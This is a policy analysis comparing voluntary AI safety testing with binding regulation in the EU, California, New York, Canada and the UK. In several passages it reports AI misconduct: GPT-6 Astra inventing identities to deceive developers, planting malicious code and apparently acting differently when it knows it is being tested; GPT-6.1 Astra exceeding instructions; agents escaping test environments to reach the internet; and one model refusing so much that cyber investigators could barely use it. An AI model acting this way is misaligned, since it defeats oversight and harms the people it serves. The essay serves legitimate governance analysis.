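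The UK institute publicly raised concerns about GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, when the model was already on sale. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that in the institute's simulations, Astra had invented identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open software projects. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently with real targets. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, replied that Astra's reasoning was uncertain and that it attacked "targets it stated were real". The institute's report did not oblige OpenAI to withdraw or repair the model.

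On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. The model was supposed to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that in tests it was highly deceptive and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

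The cancellation is good evidence that a company will sometimes act on its own bad test results even when this hurts its business. OpenAI cancelled its new model the day before its annual developer conference, and some users threatened to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI had also chosen the tests, set the standard and judged the result, and neither government's testers could have overruled it if it had decided the model was good enough. Jackson praised the decision to cancel but argued that no private company should be making it, since a competitor with the same results might have launched.

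OpenAI planned to build future versions on the same base model while it worked on the faults. To check whether a new version fixed them, testers would need to compare it with the cancelled version on the tests the cancelled version failed. Publishing that comparison would be difficult under terms like Transluce's, because OpenAI never released the cancelled model.

### How reporting fails

Reports can stay private even when a public version exists. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each participating company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. This arrangement may have persuaded the companies to share more, but a minister who read only the public report would not know what METR had told a particular company. Any findings the Canadian institute has on OpenAI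 are also not public.

A company's own summary may sound more certain than the evidence behind it. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement could still have been true, but it left out most of the doubt, and readers learned of this only because an outsider had seen both versions.

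Testers might also soften their findings to keep their access. No such case has been documented among these evaluators, but outsiders would have trouble detecting one, because a tester could drop a finding before anyone else saw a draft. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR states that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and tokens. Much of this work would be impossible without them. But METR criticised Anthropic's report in May and still received much deeper access in October.

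The pressure may be greater when more money is involved. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture will evaluate Anthropic's models under the partnership. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess. It also acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund this work and no standard for how embedded evaluators should report.

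People can also mistake the end of a test for approval, as with the reported "green light" for GPT-5.6 that a White House official disowned. This mistake is even more likely when an institute publishes nothing. An institute could reduce the risk by publicly labelling each fault, after the model's release, as "reported", "repaired according to the developer" or "repair confirmed by the institute". The GPT-5.5 jailbreak would have been labelled "repaired according to the developer", so anyone deciding whether to rely on the model would have known that the institute had not confirmed the repair.

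## How binding regulation differs, power by power

Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides what to share, what to fix and when to release. Regulators in the European Union and California now have some say in these decisions, and a Canadian bill would create another regulator. Their powers differ a good deal. None of the AI laws that set these powers would have required OpenAI to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

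### The laws and their dates

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator the most power over the models themselves. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the act's separate duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028.

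California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act covers similar companies and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws are at some legal risk, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

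Canada has no equivalent in force. On 10 June 2026 the government introduced the Safe Social Media Act (House of Commons of Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026), which would place duties on social media services, chatbots and some other websites, and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce them. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* argues that voluntary action by digital services has not kept pace with online harms. The law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) describes the bill as among the first in Canada to impose safety duties directly on chatbot operators.

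By 5 December the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. The debate has focused on banning social media accounts for under-16s and on the definition of online hate, so the clauses on chatbots may change little.

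Even a quick vote would not produce a working regulator soon. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes an opposition MP who cited the government's estimate that the new body would need 12 to 18 months, or more, before it could make rules and orders. If Parliament passed the bill in spring 2027, the commission might be ready between spring and autumn 2028, or later. *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (DLA Piper, 2026) says it may take years for every provision to apply.

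### Demanding information

A safety institute can ask a developer for documents, and the developer can answer slowly, partly or not at all. Eight weeks after Solomon said he would ask the Canadian institute to examine OpenAI's model, the two sides were still working out what the company would hand over.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand the technical documents that the act requires developers to keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, so an EU inquiry can begin with a conversation much like Solomon's, except that the developer knows a formal request backed by fines can follow.

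Bill C-34 would give the Canadian commission the powers of a superior court to summon witnesses, take evidence under oath and obtain documents. Its inspectors could also require anyone holding a relevant document to produce it by a set date.

Each chatbot operator would have to submit a digital safety plan without waiting for a request. The plan would cover the operator's risks, its safeguards, how well they work and how many staff it assigns to them. It would also have to include any criteria the company uses to decide when to notify the police about a user who may kill or seriously injure someone, and the number of such notifications. The company would have to publish most of the plan, excluding trade secrets and the circumstances of individual referrals. OpenAI's transparency page has no count of these notifications, so the public would learn something new even if the commission never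 opened an investigation.

California's law relies mainly on required reports. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a report on it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This last requirement is one of the few legal duties anywhere that covers models before release.

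All these powers are weaker against developers based abroad. A Canadian summons has little direct force against an executive in San Francisco, and the commission would probably need an American court's help to enforce it. A large fine would be a more practical threat to a company that wants to keep its Canadian customers.

### Obtaining the model

Safety institutes get access to unreleased models by agreement with developers, and the UK institute did not get access to Mythos 5.1. Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the AI Office a legal right to access models. The office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. It can demand access through the developer's API or by other technical means, including access to source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

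However, the claim applies only to models on the EU market. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, so the AI Office would probably have had no more right to it than the UK institute. The act also does not require developers to hand over a model for testing before release, so European officials depend on developers' goodwill for early access as much as British officials do.

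SB 53 gives California no power to obtain a model, and Bill C-34 includes no express power to do so. The bill would let an inspector with a warrant examine "any other thing" found in a place, and a lawyer might argue that this includes a model. Parliament could settle the question by adding one sentence to the bill.

The Canadian commission could, with the minister's approval, make agreements with federal departments to help it carry out the act. It might use one to have the Canadian institute test chatbots. The institute would provide researchers, and the commission could demand the records that the institute has had to negotiate for.

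### Inspecting procedures

Voluntary review is weakest on procedures, because the reviewer sees only the rules and cases that the company selects. Under Bill C-34, operators would have to keep all records needed to judge whether they were complying. Inspectors could enter a workplace with the occupant's consent or a warrant, copy documents and use the computers there. The bill counts remote access to a system as entry. The commission could hold hearings, which would be public unless it had a reason to close them, such as privacy or trade secrets.

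The commission could probably read users' conversations. The bill treats chats the commission receives as confidential if the operator promised the user confidentiality, and this rule would make little sense if the commission could not obtain them. Such access would remove much of the legal difficulty the Canadian institute would face in asking for old cases. But the minister could not then ask the commission for the chats, because the bill excludes personal information from what the commission must give him. Accredited researchers could not get them through the bill's data-access scheme either, because the inventory of data open to researchers excludes conversations between a chatbot and its users.

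Employees could write to the commission about their company's compliance and ask it to keep their identity secret. A member or employee of the commission who revealed their identity could be fined up to $5,000 for a first offence.

These powers raise constitutional questions. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's effects on rights under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, lists the protection against unreasonable search and seizure among the rights the bill engages. A search power may intrude on privacy only as far as reasonably necessary, so a demand for every violent conversation in Canada would be much easier to challenge than one for a single banned user's file.

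Canadian regulators have already investigated OpenAI under privacy law. Their joint investigation of ChatGPT began in 2023 and ended with a report on 6 May 2026. Dufresne (2026), in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, announced that the way OpenAI first trained ChatGPT had not respected Canadian privacy laws. The company had collected too much personal information, some of it sensitive, and had launched the product without fully addressing privacy problems it knew about. The regulators were also concerned about consent, false statements about real people, and users' inability to see, correct or delete their information.

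Under Canada's private-sector privacy law, the federal commissioner can compel witnesses and records but cannot fine a company, and must ask the Federal Court to order it to change. Dufresne instead relied on OpenAI to carry out the measures it had promised, and said he would keep monitoring the company. As with Solomon's meetings, the result was a promise from OpenAI to improve. But the privacy regulators reached a formal finding based on evidence they could compel, and OpenAI's promises respond to specific faults the finding identified. The inquiry also took about three years, during which OpenAI replaced its models several times.

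### Requiring incident reports

An institute learns of an accident inside a company when the company chooses to tell it, or from the news. Three of the laws require companies to report such accidents.

| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
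| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or for imminent danger an authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours | State officials |
| Canada, Bill C-34 | No duty to report individual incidents | None | Not applicable |

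"Undue delay" is vague, so the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets specific deadlines. Developers that sign it agree to send a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach and within ten days of learning of a death.

The definitions matter as much as the deadlines. In California, critical safety incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts as a critical safety incident if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The June breach of Australia's Medicare portal would probably not have qualified,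 since nobody was hurt. Even if it had, the report would have gone to California's government, with no duty to tell Australia's.

The laws cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face almost as poorly. The EU's duties apply to models on the market, but the model mainly responsible was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Bill C-34 covers only chatbots available to the public in Canada. California's clause on deceptive models comes closest to applying, but OpenAI could have disputed whether the agents had deceived anyone at the company and how much the catastrophic risk had risen.

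A reporting deadline also starts only when the company knows it has something to report. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet, but the leaders handling the response in July had not grasped how significant this was. A 72-hour rule might therefore have produced a report in late May or late July, depending on whose knowledge counted.

DLA Piper points out that Bill C-34 would require chatbot operators to disclose their policies and statistics, but not to report when something goes wrong. A digital safety plan would cover many months, so it would be a poor way to learn about an urgent danger.

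### Ordering changes and stopping a release

A safety institute that finds a fault can recommend a repair, but Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to require one. The Commission can tell a developer to comply with the act, reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer offers to fix the problem during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and fine the developer for breaking it.

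If the Canadian commission had reasonable grounds to believe that an operator was breaking the act, it could order the operator to take or stop any measure to ensure compliance. It could register the order with the Federal Court, which would enforce it like one of the court's own orders. The commission could also accept an undertaking, which is a written promise from the operator. Breaking that promise would be an offence.

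None of these regulators can approve or reject a frontier model before launch. The EU can withdraw a model that is already on the market. A Canadian order might take a chatbot offline in Canada if nothing less would bring it into compliance, but the bill would not apply to a model that the public could not yet use. California's attorney general can sue a company for breaking SB 53, but the act has no procedure for blocking a release. The US government came closest to stopping a launch in 2026, with a request to OpenAI and an export rule aimed at Anthropic, since the June executive order ruled out mandatory licensing under its own provisions.

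This gap may be less serious for ordinary chatbots, which a company can switch off or repair from its own servers. It matters much more for open-weight models, because an order to withdraw a model cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

### Penalties and the company's rights

A safety institute cannot fine anyone. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the act, giving misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a required measure. By early December 2026 the Commission had held this power for four months, hardly long enough for a contested case to end in a fine.

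Bill C-34 has two tiers of penalties. The commission could impose a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for breaking the act. A company that disobeyed an order, broke an undertaking or lied to the commission could instead face prosecution and a fine of up to $20 million or 5%. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

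For a developer with annual revenue of 20 billion in the relevant currency, a 3% penalty is 600 million. California's $1 million penalty is 0.005% of the same revenue, so it is better understood as a public finding of fault. Unusually, California's attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework. This makes part of a voluntary document binding, although the company can rewrite the framework if it publishes its reasons.

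The Canadian penalties could in theory grow quickly, because the bill counts each day of a continuing violation separately. Ten days at the maximum penalty would total 30% of a year's revenue. But the commission would have to consider the company's ability to pay, and the bill describes the purpose of penalties as making companies comply, not punishing them.

That wording has legal consequences. According to the Department of Justice Canada, a fine with a punitive purpose or effect triggers the Charter rights of people charged with an offence, including the right to a hearing before an independent and impartial adjudicator. Under the bill, the commission would investigate a violation, hear the company's reply and decide the penalty itself. A company facing a penalty of hundreds of millions of dollars would probably argue that it was a punishment, whatever the statute calls it.

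Companies would also have several ordinary protections. A notice of violation must identify the alleged act, the provision and the proposed penalty. The company can pay, offer an undertaking or contest the notice. If it contests the notice, the commission must decide whether a violation is more likely than not. A company that took all reasonable care has a complete defence, known as due diligence. The commission must issue any notice within three years of learning of the conduct. The bill creates no separate appeal, so a company would ask the federal courts for judicial review, in which judges mainly examine whether a decision was lawful and reasonable.

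In the EU, the Commission must show a developer its preliminary findings and hear its response before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In California, the attorney general has to bring a civil case, so a judge decides whether to impose a penalty.

Informal pressure comes with none of these protections. When ministers called OpenAI's conduct a failure in February, the company had no notice of a charge, no standard to defend itself against and nowhere to appeal. When American officials asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6, they issued no formal decision that a court could review. The protections also help the public, because a regulator that has to give written reasons leaves a record of what it found. However, they slow the regulator down, and a company with good lawyers can use them to cause long delays.

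| Power | Safety institute | EU AI Office and Commission | California | Canada's proposed commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Can ask | Yes | Set reports and published documents | Yes, including sworn evidence |
| Obtain the model | By agreement | Yes, once it is on the EU market | No | No express power |
| Inspect procedures | By agreement | Mainly through documents and questions | No dedicated power in SB 53 | Yes, with consent or a warrant |
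| Require incident reports | Can ask | Yes | Yes | No |
| Order changes | Can recommend | Yes | Only by suing | Yes, if it suspects a breach |
| Stop a release | No | Can restrict or withdraw a released model | No | Possibly, for a chatbot already in use |
| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of revenue or €15 million | $1 million per violation | 3% or $10 million; 5% or $20 million for offences |
| Company's protection | Can refuse | Hearing, then Court of Justice | Court case | Notice, reply, due diligence defence, judicial review |

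### The UK's ten gaps

*Guardrails for growth*, a report published on 18 November 2026 by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. Other jurisdictions have at least partly filled some of them.

| Gap named by the committee | Closest power in the laws compared here |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | California's definition of catastrophic risk |
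| Statutory powers for model access | EU, Article 92 |
| Independent verification of safety claims | EU power to appoint independent experts |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | California's summaries of internal risk, which are reports and not controls |
| Safety evidence before release | California's report at the time of release |
| Mandatory incident reporting | EU, California and, from 2027, New York |
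| Power to restrict or halt deployment | EU, Article 93, after release |
| Safeguards for irreversible release, such as open weights | No dedicated power |
| Liability and redress | No right to compensation in any of these laws |
| Protection for whistleblowers | California's protection for staff; confidentiality under Bill C-34 |

Three of the gaps match what the committee thinks voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee: access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when officials and a company disagree about safety. British officials had recently experienced the lack of guaranteed access, because no British statute gave ministers grounds to object to the White House's request in September.

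The committee's summary mentions incidents in which agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems. A British duty to report incidents could have brought officials into the Hugging Face case earlier, but only if it covered models in internal use. The EU's experience suggests that Parliament would need to include those models explicitly, and the committee lists internal use as a separate gap.

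The power to stop a release would matter in a case like GPT-6 Astra, which the UK institute found more prone to unauthorised attacks in its simulation than earlier OpenAI models. The institute could publish the result, but no UK authority could have ordered OpenAI to restrict the model. Even with that power, ministers could keep a model off the British market but not prevent its release elsewhere, because most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States and China, which the committee places beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach.

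Besides specific powers, the committee suggests a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. The prime minister responded to the last suggestion on 30 November by calling for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Such an agreement could be valuable, but it would not give the UK institute the right to access a model.

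### Tumbler Ridge under each law

OpenAI banned the shooter's first account in June 2025, when hardly any of these laws applied. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began two months later and California's six months later, and Bill C-34 did not yet exist. Canadian privacy law already allowed the company to warn the police in an emergency but did not require it to.

If Bill C-34 had been fully in operation by then, OpenAI would already have sent the commission its criteria for calling the police. The commission would have had to issue guidelines on when an operator "should notify" the RCMP. The bill sets the starting point at content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. This standard is lower than the "credible and imminent planning" OpenAI was looking for, and an account banned for violent content might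 well have met it.

But OpenAI could have ignored the guidelines, because the bill's list of violations covers breaches of the act, regulations, orders and undertakings, but not of guidelines. The dispute was over OpenAI's failure to call the police. The commission could have read the company's policy on this, criticised it and published a better one, but it could not have punished the company for the failure. Regulations under the bill can require other measures when a user expresses an intention to kill, and these might include a referral to the police, but nobody has yet drafted such a regulation.

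The bill's crisis duty would have applied during the conversations themselves. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately break off and direct the user to a service where they can talk to a person. DLA Piper considers this duty "almost certainly a direct response" to the shooting. The duty might have helped, but a determined user can close the window or present the plan as fiction, and the chatbot is not required to tell anyone else.

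Geist warned that covering chatbots would mean more monitoring. Under the bill, operators need not search proactively for harmful content. But its exemption for private messages covers social media and other online services, not chatbots, and a chatbot can interrupt users who express an intention to kill only if software checks what every user writes. Geist was right that the old protection would not fully carry over, although automated checking inside a chatbot is less intrusive than staff reading the messages.

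The bill's rules on what ChatGPT may say don't cover some practical help with violence. Operators would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot encourages killing or communicates content that incites violence, which the bill defines as actively encouraging or threatening it. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had discussed the effect of a shotgun in a classroom, and a chatbot can give that kind of information in a neutral tone without encouraging violence. The bill's definition of terrorist content covers instruction and training, but only for attacks with a political, religious or ideological purpose. Parliament could close the gap by adding practical help with violence to the list of harmful behaviours.

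After the shooting, the bill would have made a much bigger difference. In February 2026 the commission could have summoned the leaders who decided not to call the police, demanded the criteria in use the previous June and obtained both accounts' chats. Solomon was still asking about the referral threshold at the end of April, and the public did not learn what was in the chats until September. In 2025, employees who had wanted to alert the police could have told the commission in confidence, but that would have mattered only if the commission had acted quickly.

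| Law, if fully in force | What officials could have demanded, and when | Duty to tell the police about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Bill C-34 | Criteria before the ban; witnesses, records and chats after the shooting | No, only guidelines |
| EU AI Act | Documents on the model and access to test it, at any time after its release | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | An explanation of why the company did not report its suspicion | Yes, if ChatGPT is a hosting service |
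| California, SB 53 | Probably nothing specific to this case | No |
| Canadian privacy law | Records of how OpenAI handled the user's information | No, but it permits a warning |

Under the AI Act, the AI Office could have tested whether the model helped people plan attacks. It might also have expected a report from OpenAI, because serious incidents include those in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a death. OpenAI would probably have disputed that its chatbot led to these deaths. The inquiry would not have covered the decision about the police, because the act regulates models and not a company's dealings with individual users.

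The European law closest to the Canadian ministers' demand is the Digital Services Act, an older law about online platforms. Article 18 requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life, including one that is likely to happen. OpenAI's reviewers had read the account and banned it, so a European regulator could at least have asked why that did not amount to a suspicion. But the duty covers services that store information at a user's request, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot is one.

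California's law would have added almost nothing, because the shooter killed eight people, far below the law's catastrophic-risk threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, and OpenAI had not lost control of its model. New York's law targets similar large-scale dangers. Both were written for a model that helps someone release a pathogen. A legislature that wants to deal with one violent user needs a different statute.

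None of the laws would have produced the police contacts faster either. OpenAI promised Canada a direct line to law enforcement two days after ministers asked for one, whereas a regulator would have had to identify a breach, draft an order and hear the company's objections. Bill C-34 also does not specifically require companies to detect people who return after a ban, so the shooter's second account could have gone unnoticed under the new law too.

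## Deciding when to ask and when to legislate

Canadian ministers got a promise of police contacts from OpenAI by asking, but more than nine months after their first meeting, nobody had published a report on how OpenAI's staff decide when to call the police. Whether a government should ask or legislate depends largely on what it needs from a company, such as a promise or a public report on how the company makes decisions.

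### The case for asking

Requests are faster than legislation. OpenAI repaired two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of the US centre's report, while the regulator in Canada's Bill C-34 may be unable to make orders until 2028. But companies tend to answer quickly when they give up little by answering. On 10 August 2026, dozens of members of the US Congress, led by Greg Casar, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent security incidents. Both companies had sent some within about three weeks, but Casar told OpenAI, "You have failed to release the logs like the letter asked," according to a 2 September statement from his office (Representative Greg Casar's office, 2026).

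Developers may also tell a tester things they would hide from an enforcer. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a government witness argued that the UK institute "complements the regulatory regimes we have" because it understands models in more depth before release. Events in 2025 support this. OpenAI and Anthropic gave institutes unprotected versions of their models though no law required it, and even the EU's AI Act gives officials no right to a model before it is on the market. This openness about models did not extend to accidents. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack about eight weeks after its staff first saw an agent reach the internet.

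Another argument is that officials should learn before they set rules. The UK institute cut its estimate of the doubling time for models' cyber abilities from eight months to 4.7, so a legal threshold based on the older figure would have become outdated. But a government can go on learning indefinitely. In September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the UK had tested models for three years and that testing was "good but clearly insufficient" (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). He was arguing for stronger defences, not for an AI law, but his remark makes it harder to defend testing as a sufficient policy.

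Finally, a minister can make requests of a foreign company that domestic law may not cover. OpenAI sent senior staff to Ottawa when Solomon summoned them. But even a small country's law has some force over a foreign company that wants customers there, and India assumed its own law did when it gave X 72 hours to respond over Grok. This reason for asking rather than legislating is therefore strongest for unreleased models, because the company has no local customers for them to lose.

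### The case for legislating

Under a voluntary arrangement, a careful company pays for precautions that its competitors can skip. After the Hugging Face attack, the American consumer group Public Citizen called for legal safeguards in its *Congressional Open Letter* (2026), arguing that voluntary alliances could not compel anyone to take part or set uniform standards. Google and Meta, for example, stayed out of the Paris Call, and OpenAI's safety framework lets it relax its requirements when a competitor is less careful. A legal duty on every developer would remove that excuse for relaxing them. But laws can have gaps too. California's main duties cover only large developers.

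A legal right of access would not depend on a company's willingness to cooperate or on who is president of the United States. British testers had trouble getting access before Donald Trump returned to office. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 MPs found the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the 2023 summit. The White House's request in September 2026 cut off access for a different reason, unrelated to the institute's conduct. But even a British statute might not have made Anthropic defy Washington.

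Supporters of legislation also want the public to be able to hold someone responsible. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee writes that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which accountability exists when an outside body can see what an organisation did, make it justify its conduct and impose consequences. In the Tumbler Ridge case, Canadian ministers saw little of OpenAI's evidence, heard a partial justification and had no penalty to impose.

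Parliaments can obtain information and debate it without a new law. On 13 October 2026, British MPs heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain why they had left, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, concluded that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control" (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). However, the MPs could not impose consequences.

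Binding power does not guarantee openness either. The US Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic had legal force, but the government never published its assessment of the danger.

Changing the rules on who is liable for harm caused by AI requires legislation, whatever the companies promise. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), objects that powerful developers can pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent harm. A developer might volunteer to accept more liability in one contract, but ministers cannot change the rule for everyone by asking.

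### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argue that regulators should combine asking and legislating, which much of this debate treats as alternatives. A regulator starts with persuasion, moves to harsher measures if the company does not cooperate, and returns to persuasion once it does. Ayres and Braithwaite draw these measures as a pyramid with persuasion at the wide base, because they think regulators should settle most cases there.

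| Step, from the base up | Closest example for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Solomon's meeting with OpenAI |
| Warning letter | India's notice to X about Grok |
| Civil penalty | A European Commission fine under the AI Act |
| Criminal penalty | Prosecution under Bill C-34 for disobeying an order |
| Suspending a licence | The US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Revoking a licence | A Commission order to withdraw a model from the EU market |

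Persuasion takes few resources, and punishing a company that was willing to cooperate can make it resentful and defensive. But some companies cooperate only because they expect something worse if they refuse. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore argue that having severe penalties available makes gentle methods more effective, even if the regulator rarely uses those penalties. They also want intermediate measures, because companies know that a regulator whose only penalty is drastic will seldom dare to use it.

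Such a threat needs three things: the government must be able to carry it out, the company must know what would trigger it, and officials must be able to see whether the company has complied. A simple calculation shows how these conditions interact. Suppose a safety measure would cost a developer £5 million, and the law that ministers threaten would cost it £100 million. Ministers have a 40% chance of noticing a refusal, and a refusal they notice raises the chance of the law by 10 percentage points. The expected cost of refusing is:

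0.4 × 0.1 × £100 million = £4 million

On cost alone, the developer would refuse. If an outside auditor raised the chance of detection to 80%, the expected cost would double to £8 million and the developer would agree. Better checking can therefore be as effective as a stronger threat. Real companies also care about their reputations, and many of their staff care about safety, so this model describes the least cooperative case.

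The 10 points in the example are how much a company's refusal raises the chance of legislation. If ministers will legislate whatever the company does, or will never legislate, refusing doesn't change that chance and the threat has no effect.

A threat of legislation is also less targeted than a fine on the company that misbehaved, because a new law usually binds its competitors too. A cooperative company may end up regulated because another one refused to cooperate. Ministers can reduce this problem by promising, for instance, that the law will require fewer inspections of companies with a good record.

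### Whether three governments can make the threat work

In February 2026, Canada's Sean Fraser threatened OpenAI with legislation, but the government could not easily follow through because it had no bill before Parliament. Fraser also did not say which changes would be enough to avoid a law, and the Canadian institute could not see whether OpenAI had made them. The government now has Bill C-34 and a majority to pass it, so OpenAI can no longer avoid a law by cooperating, though it can still try to influence the regulations that follow.

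If it passes, the bill would create most of an enforcement pyramid, with written undertakings, orders, penalties and prosecution. But its guidelines on calling the police, the issue that started the dispute, would be unenforceable, so the commission could rely only on persuasion there until ministers made a regulation.

The UK has good access to models through its institute, but the threat behind its requests is weak. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models, but it has not introduced any. PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reports that days before Andy Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump officials that he would not target American technology firms. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech at Imperial College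 London on 12 October, Narayan promised that "We will legislate wherever necessary," but he named no event that would make legislation necessary.

The British threat to regulate is more credible for chatbots. In May an MP asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments through the institute were insufficient. He replied that rules already applied to AI at the point of use and that ministers had taken powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make unregulated chatbots follow rules on illegal content (Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026). Ministers can threaten to use these powers without first winning a vote on a new act. But the powers would not give the institute access to unreleased models.

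The United States proved in June that it could carry out a threat. Companies know much less about what would trigger one, because the cyber benchmarks are classified and the White House has not published its framework. Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration asking it to explain its standards, as Warner's office announced in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) warns that customers may switch to Chinese models if a "black-box U.S. Government process" can suddenly cut off American ones. It adds that American developers may overcorrect, and mentions a frontier model that refused so many requests that it was of little use for investigating cyberattacks.

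American officials can therefore try persuasion or force a shutdown, but they have few options in between. With a milder power, they might have ordered Anthropic to fix the reported jailbreak in Fable 5 within a week. A published list of smaller penalties would make their power less alarming and more useful.

### The dispute in Britain

On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the Hugging Face attack. In her letter, published by the House of Commons as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether the government believed that voluntary commitments "remain sufficient in light of this incident" or was considering new statutory requirements. She also asked what reporting rules covered such incidents and whether they were adequate, and requested answers by 18 September.

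The letter also raised a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah asked what assessment officials had made before agreeing to this. Her question matters for voluntary oversight because a system that depends on good relations between officials and companies needs clear rules about people who work for both.

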